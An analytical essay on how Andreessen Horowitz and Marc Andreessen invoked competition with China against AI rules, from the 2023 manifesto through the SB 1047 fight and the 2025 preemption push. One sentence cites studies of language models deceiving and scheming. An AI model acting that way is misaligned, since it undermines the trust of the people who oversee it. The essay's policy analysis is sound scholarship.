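# Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and the China argument against AI regulation, 2023–2026

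## The 2023 essay that named China as the greatest AI risk

Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is a Californian venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Since 2023 it has campaigned against many proposed rules on artificial intelligence, and much of its case concerns China. The China argument is that the United States should reject a given AI rule because the rule would slow American developers and help China take the lead. The best-known early statement of this argument is in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of about 7,000 words that Andreessen published on the firm's website in June of that year.

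Technology companies had used the China argument before. In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the idea. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), a report critical of the industry, lists later uses of the argument against a federal data protection law and a 2022 package of antitrust bills. Andreessen went further and ranked Chinese dominance above everything else people feared from AI, including human extinction.

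### The firm and its stake in AI

Andreessen became known in the 1990s for Mosaic, which Shin (2023), writing in Fortune, calls the first widely used web browser. As an investor he has also written many essays, and his 2011 phrase "software is eating the world" became an industry slogan.

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young private companies. It typically charges those investors a yearly fee of around 2 percent of the fund and keeps around 20 percent of any profit. The fund usually makes its profit when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Most startups return little, so a fund depends on a few very large successes. A firm with big holdings in AI therefore gains when AI companies grow quickly, and a rule that makes models more expensive to build or riskier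 to release can reduce those gains. A rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow would hurt a startup investor more than it hurts those companies.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which was building its own AI models. His firm also runs a practice called "American Dynamism", which the AI Now Institute describes as a vehicle for investment in fields of national interest, including defence and aerospace. Andreessen did not hide his ties to AI, and closed the essay by saying that he and his firm were thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they could.

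### What the essay says

A week before the essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen later told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

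He takes up five fears in turn and rejects four. He calls the idea that AI will kill everyone a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He says those who hold the idea offer no testable hypothesis and compares them to an apocalyptic cult. In response to the fear that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation, he argues that any system for restricting AI's output will grow into censorship, as he believes happened on social media. He attributes the fear of mass unemployment to an old economic mistake, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. In his account, machines lower prices, which frees up spending that creates new jobs. He also argues that AI will not lead to inequality, because the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it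 to everybody.

The toaster comparison has held up worse than the essay's other arguments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites several later studies of deception and scheming in language models, none of which depends on a machine being alive.

Andreessen accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but he denies that it calls for new controls on the technology. He argues that hacking, theft and bioweapons are already crimes, and that governments should prosecute them and use AI for defence. This is an early form of a principle that a16z later repeated often, that the law should regulate the use of AI and not its development. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, quotes an IBM executive who also asked for rules on specific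 uses of AI instead of rules on "the technology itself".

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation with the theory of "Baptists and bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. In Andreessen's telling, sincere Christian reformers campaigned for the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, and criminals made fortunes selling illegal liquor. He compares the Baptists to people who truly believe AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers to chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out startups and open-source competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a banking law after which, he writes, the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew even larger. Economists call it regulatory capture when established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. Andreessen repeated the charge that July, saying that big companies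 wanted "a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported.

Andreessen stretches the category of bootlegger, though, saying that researchers and campaigners who draw a salary or a grant for work on AI risk probably belong in it too. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs replied in marginal notes on the essay that Andreessen never asks the same question about himself, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. That is a fair point, but it doesn't refute Andreessen's argument. Andreessen had acknowledged the same limit in his own attack, saying that impugning motives "isn't sufficient" and that the claims need an answer on their merits.

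The essay lists China last, as the "final, and real" risk. Andreessen writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of authoritarian population control, "full stop", and intends to spread that vision through its 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He concludes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. His proposed strategy is "We win, they lose", which he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War.

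He ends with five recommendations:

- Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors.
- Startups should do the same, with neither obstruction nor assistance from government.
- Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments and companies should work together to use AI against crime, attack and wider problems such as disease.
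- The private sector, scientists and governments should together drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", including inside China.

### The argument in four premises

As a reason to reject a particular rule, the China argument needs four premises:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would do grave harm.
2. The American lead is small.
3. The proposed rule would slow American developers materially.
4. No other measure would protect the lead at lower cost.

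A person can think China is a serious danger and still support the rule. If the US lead over China is large, a modest delay does little harm. If the rule barely slows anyone, China gains little from it. And if limits on chip sales can protect the lead with less harm than dropping the rule would, the United States can keep both.

Andreessen argues properly for only one of the four, the harm of a Chinese lead. He links to reporting on Chinese surveillance, an account of China's digital projects abroad and a translation of the 2017 plan. The concern about surveillance is serious, but "full stop" overstates it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the 2017 plan to a broad economic strategy that sought new sources of growth and included the industrial programme Made in China 2025. Andreessen also doesn't show what a Chinese lead would add to these harms, since a government can watch its citizens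 and sell cameras to other governments without having the world's best AI models.

Andreessen doesn't estimate the size of the American lead, and his argument that nobody can ban AI suggests that a lead would be hard to keep. He says that AI is the easiest material in the world to obtain, that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, and that it will be everywhere, "like air". If so, American advances will reach China quickly too, and even more quickly if open-source developers face no barriers. One could answer that a short lead is still worth having and that delay matters more when the gap is narrow, but Andreessen doesn't make that case.

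Andreessen's discussion of the burden on developers is mostly about regulatory capture. If regulation does hand the market to a few large companies, those may well be the companies closest to the frontier, and they could keep building at full speed. Capture would hurt startups and their investors, and it might harm consumers, but that is different from slowing the whole country down. Andreessen connects the two through competition, saying that startups continuously motivate big companies to do their best. That is plausible over a period of years, but it doesn't show how many months a testing requirement, for example, would delay developers. He discusses a total ban on AI at more length, and a ban is much easier to argue against than a testing requirement.

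Andreessen does not mention ways to protect the American lead in AI with fewer drawbacks, such as the broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment that the Biden administration had imposed in October 2022, eight months before the essay. His fifth recommendation is also compatible with some regulation, since a government can put its full power behind American AI and still ask developers to test their models.

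### The July 2023 remark

Some weeks later, Andreessen said on the Joe Rogan Experience that he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington, and that they "go very differently" depending on whether China comes up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). By his account, in the conversation without China, the American government hates the technology companies and wants to damage them, and the companies look for a way out. Once China comes up, the same official says that American companies need to succeed and "beat the Chinese".

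Critics can read this as a lobbyist describing his best tool, since the official stops being hostile without learning anything new about what the rule under discussion would cost or prevent. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the same effect to Transformer, calling it an "open secret" in Washington that anything will get done if the word China is attached to it.

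The rest of the interview supports a kinder reading. Andreessen called the domestic debates "interesting and maybe important" but said the bigger question was what kind of world people would live in fifty years later. He described Chinese companies offering foreign leaders surveillance systems for controlling their populations, and he hoped that people would "start thinking outside just our own borders". On this reading, officials change their minds because they have remembered something more important. He also said all this on one of the most popular podcasts in the world, which counts slightly in his favour because someone using a trick would probably not disclose it to such a large audience.

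The remark is consistent with both readings. It is good evidence that the China argument works on officials, but weak evidence of why Andreessen makes it. An argument that changes minds this easily deserves more checking than most, because people who hear it may stop examining the rule.

### Critics of race rhetoric, and the reply

Like Andreessen, industry witnesses at the Senate hearings frequently invoked competition between countries, and a number of senators then took up the theme, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. The AI Now Institute argues that such talk makes calls for accountability seem harmful to the nation. It also notes that the talk can hurt the industry, since the same rivalry led to the chip controls that caused companies such as Nvidia to lose a huge market.

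Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has argued bluntly against describing AI as a race that one country must win. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote the line and largely agree, adding that some of those actors probably believe what they say. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race is among American companies.

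Some evidence suggests that China has no state-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work). According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main national blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to pool computing power, as such a project would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and published plans reveal little about secret ones. Transformer is also not a neutral source. Its history draws on a paper that its editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

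Critics also ask what "leading" means. One critique in Lawfare points out that a race implies a finish line and that AI has none. China may also be measuring success differently. A writer in American Affairs suggests that its leaders have sincerely judged that the benefits will come more from spreading AI through the economy than from having the most advanced model. The United States could then be ahead in model capability and behind in adoption. A safety duty on a handful of frontier developers would mostly affect the lead in capability.

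In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a legal scholar at Peking University, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a temporary advantage. But someone who fears losing the lead would cite the same two percent gap in support of their view. Abiri's further claim that good regulation often speeds up innovation is less secure because, as he notes, much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules.

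China regulates AI too. In April 2023, two months before Andreessen's essay, its internet regulator published draft rules that would require companies to undergo a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and the content to reflect "core socialist values". The rules are evidence against the idea that Chinese AI companies face no regulatory burden. They do not prove that safety rules impose little burden, and they are no model for American law, because censorship is a large part of their purpose.

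The last worry is that talk of a race will start one. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first but may feel compelled to try if Americans insist that they are in a race. Both sides would then have less time for safety work and less reason to share it. There is little direct evidence for this. Transformer reports an anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the White House's AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

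Defenders of the race view reply that the technology itself creates the rivalry, which would continue even if people described it differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing heavily in it. A country's progress can threaten a rival even if the country isn't seeking superintelligence, and the rival cannot safely wait for proof of its intentions. This is a strong answer to the charge that the race is a fiction, and it also explains why people with no stake in an AI company hold the race view.

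Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024 and argued that a lead is good for safety. A country that is comfortably ahead can "cash in" part of its advantage and use the time to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would want to use its lead that way and that China would do nothing as it fell behind. Aschenbrenner's argument also conflicts with Andreessen's views. It works only if advanced AI might slip out of human control, which Andreessen calls superstition, and it recommends slowing down at the moment when he wants maximum speed.

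Most of this reply concerns the harm that a Chinese lead would do. Someone who accepts all of it would still need to know what a given rule requires, how long compliance would take, and whether chip controls or public investment would protect the American lead at lower cost. Andreessen's 2023 essay names no AI bill, so it gave readers no specific rule whose effects they could measure.

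## The Little Tech agenda and the 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. a16z campaigned against the bill through the summer. In July the firm's founders published "The Little Tech Agenda", a political programme to defend the interests of startups.

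### The Little Tech agenda

"Little Tech" is a16z's name for technology startups, as opposed to established "Big Tech" companies. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the "#1 threat" to startups. It argues that American power rests on technology, the economy and the military, each of which supports the other two. It describes startups, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla, as the "vanguard" of technology, and concludes that a government that holds them back also weakens the economy and the military.

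"The Little Tech Agenda" names China once, near the end, in a request for a government-wide programme to help American technology companies succeed abroad "against a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". Most EU members are American allies, so the pairing makes more sense as a list of obstacles to American companies than of military threats. The request also goes beyond Andreessen's advice in 2023 that government should neither obstruct nor assist startups. Few of the agenda's specific complaints have any link to China. It objects to enforcement against blockchain companies, to antitrust officials who stop big companies from buying startups, and to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets not yet sold.

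Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, dismissed the agenda as a venture capital "wish list" in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He pointed out that a16z had put nearly $50 million into political action committees. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, which spent $10 million against one candidate, Katie Porter. Karpf also noted that a16z is happy for Big Tech to buy startups, since the firm profits from the sales.

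The firm's answer, already in the agenda, is regulatory capture. Andreessen and Horowitz write that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them", and that startups lose because they rarely show up in Washington. This argument has some merit, and the hope of a sale does draw money into startups. Karpf's evidence shows that the firm's political positions follow its investments, which the founders more or less admit when they say their political work is "entirely focused" on Little Tech. The founders don't show that every policy that costs startups money also causes the United States to lose its lead.

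On 16 July, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' technology policies in *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their podcast, and endorsed Donald Trump. According to CryptoSlate's *Andreessen Horowitz founders break rank to endorse Trump*, Horowitz said Trump had told them at a recent dinner that AI was "very scary" but that "we absolutely have to win because if we don't win, China wins". The quotes come from Horowitz's account of a private conversation, which he gave while making the case for Trump.

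*Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Andreessen made a similar point about Trump and the race with China. That argument supported his endorsement, but by his own account the "final straw" was the tax on unrealised gains, which he said would end venture capital. His main complaint about President Biden's executive order on AI was that it would set up "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies.

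### What the bill required

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, after several rounds of amendment. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the duties applied to a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

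In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, put the bill's threshold at roughly ten times the computing power behind any existing model. In August, no available model reached the threshold, according to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

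Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The main examples were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
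- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill banned release if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained. It also required a yearly outside audit from 2026, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers. The state attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations.

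People disagreed about how burdensome the requirements were. The Assembly committee called them "not onerous", partly because developers said they already did similar tests. The law firm Orrick (2024) told its clients in July that the bill would impose "substantial compliance obligations". Both descriptions can be true, since substantial obligations can still be small next to the cost of a $100 million training run. The number of months of delay matters most for the China argument, but neither side gave an estimate.

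Critics won substantive changes to the bill. An early version exempted developers from most duties if they certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because a developer cannot test a model before it exists. The committee removed the exemption. Later amendments added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".

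### The campaign and the August letter

a16z made its public case in June. Anjney Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, urged Californians to call their representatives and vote the bill down. Midha, then a general partner at the firm, said that law should target "misuses, not models", the principle that Andreessen had sketched a year earlier. He called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and predicted that startups would leave for friendlier states or countries. He also said that America faced "adversarial countries" that were not slowing down, which made the bill a kind of "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". He never named China.

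Wiener replied on 1 July to a16z and to Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused both of frightening founders with false claims and asked them for detailed proposals to improve the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter, which its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed. He listed seven objections:

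1. The bill's shifting thresholds would reach startups.
2. Criminal penalties would deter innovation.
3. Developers would face new civil liability.
4. California's economy would suffer.
5. Key terms were vague.
6. The shutdown duty, or "kill switch", was too burdensome.
7. The bill favoured closed models over open-source ones.

Ramaswamy also argued that the bill would unlawfully burden interstate commerce, that a state cannot regulate conduct beyond its borders, and that existing law already forbids the worst harms.

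None of the letter's seven objections is about China, which comes up in only two passages. In the opening pages, Ramaswamy writes that Chinese companies in particular are "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models, and that this makes it "the worst time" for unproven burdens. He cites a New York Times report from eight days earlier. In the section on California's economy, he warns that developers may leave for other states and countries, including China. Very little of the letter's case depends on China, since all seven objections would stand without these passages.

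The first passage supports one of the four premises the China argument needs, that the American lead is small. But Ramaswamy doesn't estimate how much the bill would slow American developers, and parts of his letter suggest that the leading companies would cope with it. He says that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. The same objection applies to his letter as to Andreessen's essay, that harm to startups and their investors wouldn't necessarily slow the companies closest to the frontier.

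The warning that developers would leave for China has even less support. Ramaswamy's examples of companies that moved or expanded elsewhere are Apple, HP and Tesla, which went to North Carolina and Texas. He also cites Apple and Meta for keeping AI products out of the EU, but withholding a product from a market is different from moving research abroad. Wiener maintained that SB 1047 would cover any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. If so, a company that moved to Texas or Shanghai would still be covered if it wanted to keep its Californian customers, and a Chinese developer selling in California would face the same duties. Ramaswamy disputed this because the bill's text never said that a developer had to do business in the state.

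### Startups, perjury and open models

On startups, Wiener was largely right about the bill as it stood. Ramaswamy wrote that even young AI companies "routinely" have training costs above $100 million, citing the many, including several funded by a16z, that had raised more than that from investors to pay for training. But the bill counted only the computing cost of training one model. A company that raises $100 million may spread it over several models and years, and also has to pay for salaries and data. Some startups might eventually have crossed the threshold, but they would have been well funded and not small.

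Ramaswamy also wrote that three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B, already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The comparison fails because that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and these models had reached the figure through their whole original training.

He was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, at least in the June draft, and the Legislature later added one. His claim that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" doesn't fit the June draft or the final bill. Both put the duties on a "developer", meaning someone who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power.

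Both Midha and Ramaswamy predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many more companies. Midha argued that computing was getting cheaper and methods more efficient, but those trends would reduce the number of training runs that cost $100 million. Ramaswamy made a better argument, that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. Starting in 2027, regulators could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but only a new law could have lowered the $100 million minimum.

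The perjury dispute concerned a certificate about a model's risks that developers would have had to sign under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator told founders that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". This was false, because perjury requires knowingly stating something untrue, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explained. Midha was vaguer, saying that no rational founder would "risk jail time". Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about the legal standard, but argued that officers would still worry about which risks to list and that lawyers would tell them to list everything. That worry about paperwork is reasonable, but it does not mean that developers could have gone to prison for an honest mistake. The final bill required a signed statement of compliance without the perjury wording.

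Wiener slightly understated developers' liability under the bill. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", but the June draft also allowed a lawsuit over an imminent threat to public safety.

a16z was on firmer ground about shutdowns. Wiener said the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. In the June draft the words about control followed "covered model derivatives" but not "a covered model", as Ramaswamy observed. The same draft counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, though, so copies that other people had downloaded were probably exempt already. The final text settled the question by limiting shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company could therefore publish a model without keeping a switch that worked on everyone's computers.

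The bill could still have discouraged the release of very large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. Developers had to test for what might happen after others modified their models, including by removing safeguards. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the June draft made developers responsible for their models' safety even after heavy fine-tuning by others, and wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". The duty was later softened to "reasonable care", but a company cannot take back parameters it has published. The open-model objection had the most potential as a China argument, because developers who lose access to American open models could build on Chinese ones. Ramaswamy didn't make that connection. Midha came closest, calling for open-source work with allies so that America would not fall behind its adversaries.

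*Lies and deception*, an article co-written by Garrison Lovely, was the harshest attack on the campaign. It accuses a16z of "outright lies" and singles out two claims. The first was Midha's statement that developers must prove their models "can't possibly" be used for the listed harms. The article is right about this, since the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly said that this did not mean certainty. The second was that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI. This claim was exaggerated, but the bill's loose June wording made it more excusable than the article allows. The article grants that some critics of the bill argued in good faith. Neither it nor Wiener's letter discusses China.

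### Wider opposition and the veto

Opposition extended beyond venture capital. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that the shutdown provision would "devastate the open-source community". Lovely and his co-author noted that she had not disclosed a16z's investment in her AI company. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, also opposed the bill. Several Californian Democrats in Congress did too, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker. Lofgren and others wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would force companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, though the final text only required companies to "consider" it.

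Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic's support came late, since The Nation (2024) had reported in mid-August that no major AI company backed the bill. If SB 1047 had favored the largest companies, more of them would probably have supported it. Their opposition makes a plot by incumbents unlikely, but it doesn't settle the charge of regulatory capture, because a rule can protect big companies that dislike it.

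The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred researchers at leading AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' perspective, describes a16z's campaign as "especially public-facing, confrontational". The firm also worked in private and, according to Lovely, hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

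Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

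Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He mentioned innovation, and his concern with how people use a system resembles a16z's preference for regulating use. But his first reason suggests that a better law might cover more models, the opposite of what a16z wanted. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. The message may omit his private reasons, but it offers no evidence that the China argument decided the outcome.

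Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024). That December, Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had been one of the bill's most forceful opponents, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill without the liability for catastrophic harm that a16z had fought (Transformer, *SB 53 might actually pass*).

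## The 2025 push for federal rules that override state AI laws

Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, but legislators in California and other states kept writing AI bills. In 2025 a16z asked the federal government for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The firm emphasized China more in this campaign than in its letter against SB 1047, mainly because of a model that a Chinese company released that January.

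### DeepSeek R1 as a warning

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and it came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. American politicians compared the release to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957.

Two weeks later, a16z's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, used R1 to argue against state AI laws. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) argued that if even a handful of states set different rules for AI models, developers would have to spend money and assign engineers to compliance, and would improve their products more slowly. Users would then turn to products from other countries, perhaps from adversaries such as China and Russia. He wrote that DeepSeek had made this risk "our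 current reality". He added that Texas and California had not set America's space policy when the country set out to win the space race.

Although R1 is good evidence that the American lead was small, as the China argument requires, it does little to show that state laws were shrinking that lead. When R1 appeared, no state had a law in force on how companies build frontier models. DeepSeek had caught up while its American rivals faced almost none of the rules Perault warned about, and while it was itself subject to China's censorship and security requirements. The space comparison is also loose, because the federal government ran and paid for the moon programme, whereas private companies build AI models and sell them in every state.

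DeepSeek's R1 strengthened the case for checking what a rule would cost, but Perault gave no figure for that cost. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column on the industry's wish lists that spring, accused technology companies of using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies.

### What a16z asked the White House for

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comment. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) set out the firm's submission that March, which called for federal leadership over a national AI market, regulation of harms instead of model development, and public investment in infrastructure and talent. They warned that the United States risked surrendering its leadership to other countries,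 "particularly China", if policy did not let Little Tech compete.

They overstated the role of startups, writing that startups, not Big Tech, had made all recent cutting-edge AI products. Google and Meta had both released leading models. The startups closest to the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised billions of dollars and could afford many lawyers.

Under the request for federal primacy, Washington would regulate how companies build models and the states would police harmful conduct within their borders. This would supposedly help against China in the way Perault had described in February, with fewer conflicting rules leading to better American products. That effect is possible but indirect, and a16z had reasons to want federal primacy regardless of China. It had already objected to state burdens on interstate commerce in its letter against SB 1047, and a single set of rules would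 cut costs for companies it owns shares in.

The request to regulate harms but not development repeated a principle the firm had held since before DeepSeek. Ramaswamy and colleagues defended it on mostly domestic grounds, writing that the law doesn't dictate how to build a computer but does forbid using one to hurt somebody. The argument involved China only through the general claim that burdened companies compete less well. Perault made that claim in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), where he called rules on model development "a tax on math".

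The firm wanted the administration to clarify that existing copyright law protects developers who train models on other people's work. The link to China is more concrete here. Perault (2025), in *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure*, wrote that Chinese developers appear to train on a broader body of data. American developers could have to pay for copyrighted text while their Chinese rivals paid nothing. But publishers were already suing AI companies, so developers and their investors stood to save a great deal of money whatever China did. The administration could do little more than state a view, because courts decide what existing copyright law permits.

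Public computing resources have the most direct link to competition with China. a16z proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which would give startups and researchers access to computing power, data and tools for testing models. Perault added vouchers for commercial cloud services, regional computing centres and a larger power grid, and pointed to the Bank of China's five-year, $137 billion commitment to support China's AI supply chain. More computing power and electricity would strengthen American developers whether or not any state law survived. This pillar slightly weakens the case for the others, because it offers a way to protect the American lead without dropping a safety rule. The spending would also subsidise the kind of company that a16z funds.

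Worker training included updated apprenticeships, technical certificates and AI literacy courses. Ramaswamy and colleagues linked only one occupation to China, the labelling of data for AI systems. They wrote that the Chinese government supports these jobs, which gives its companies an advantage. The rest of the training programme would suit almost any growing industry.

Of the five requests, public computing clearly serves competition with China, and copyright and data labelling plausibly do. The firm would most likely have sought federal primacy and freedom from development rules even without China, and those two requests would remove the most regulation. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not mention limits on chip sales to China, the existing measure aimed most directly at Chinese developers.

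### The AI Action Plan

The administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Several of its recommendations resemble a16z's, including support for open-weight models, wider access to computing power for startups and academics, a stronger power grid and AI training for workers. The plan also directs federal agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules.

The two differ on other points. The plan did not override state laws, and said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" ones that do not unduly restrict innovation. It left out the copyright request, and called for stronger enforcement of chip controls and for federal evaluation of the most advanced models for national security risks.

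The similarities are weak evidence that a16z shaped the plan. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) shows how many other people and organisations sent in ideas, and several of the shared recommendations were common ones. The language of a contest also predated the submissions. Trump's January order, which OpenAI (2025) quoted at the start of its submission, had already made America's "global dominance" in AI national policy. But a16z did have a sympathetic adviser on AI in the White House, its former partner Sriram Krishnan. His role makes the firm's influence plausible but doesn't show which recommendations, if any, came from a16z.

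Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), partners at the firm, discussed Washington's move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" in *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast episode released that August. They named China's rapid progress as one of the causes.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In his February article, Perault had also raised the idea of a moratorium on state AI regulation, which a bipartisan House task force had discussed. States would not regulate AI for a set period while researchers gathered evidence on the costs and benefits of AI and AI rules. He presented this as a learning period that left "the door open to future state regulation".

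In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. This went further than a16z's public position. The ban covered many rules on the use of AI, which the firm said states should keep, and the bill put no federal rules for model developers in their place. State officials from both parties and campaigners for children's online safety objected. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money and considered a shorter version. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

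Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and he threatened some states' broadband funding. Like a16z, he described AI as a race with foreign adversaries. Johnston (2026) wrote in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm had "successfully pushed" for the order.

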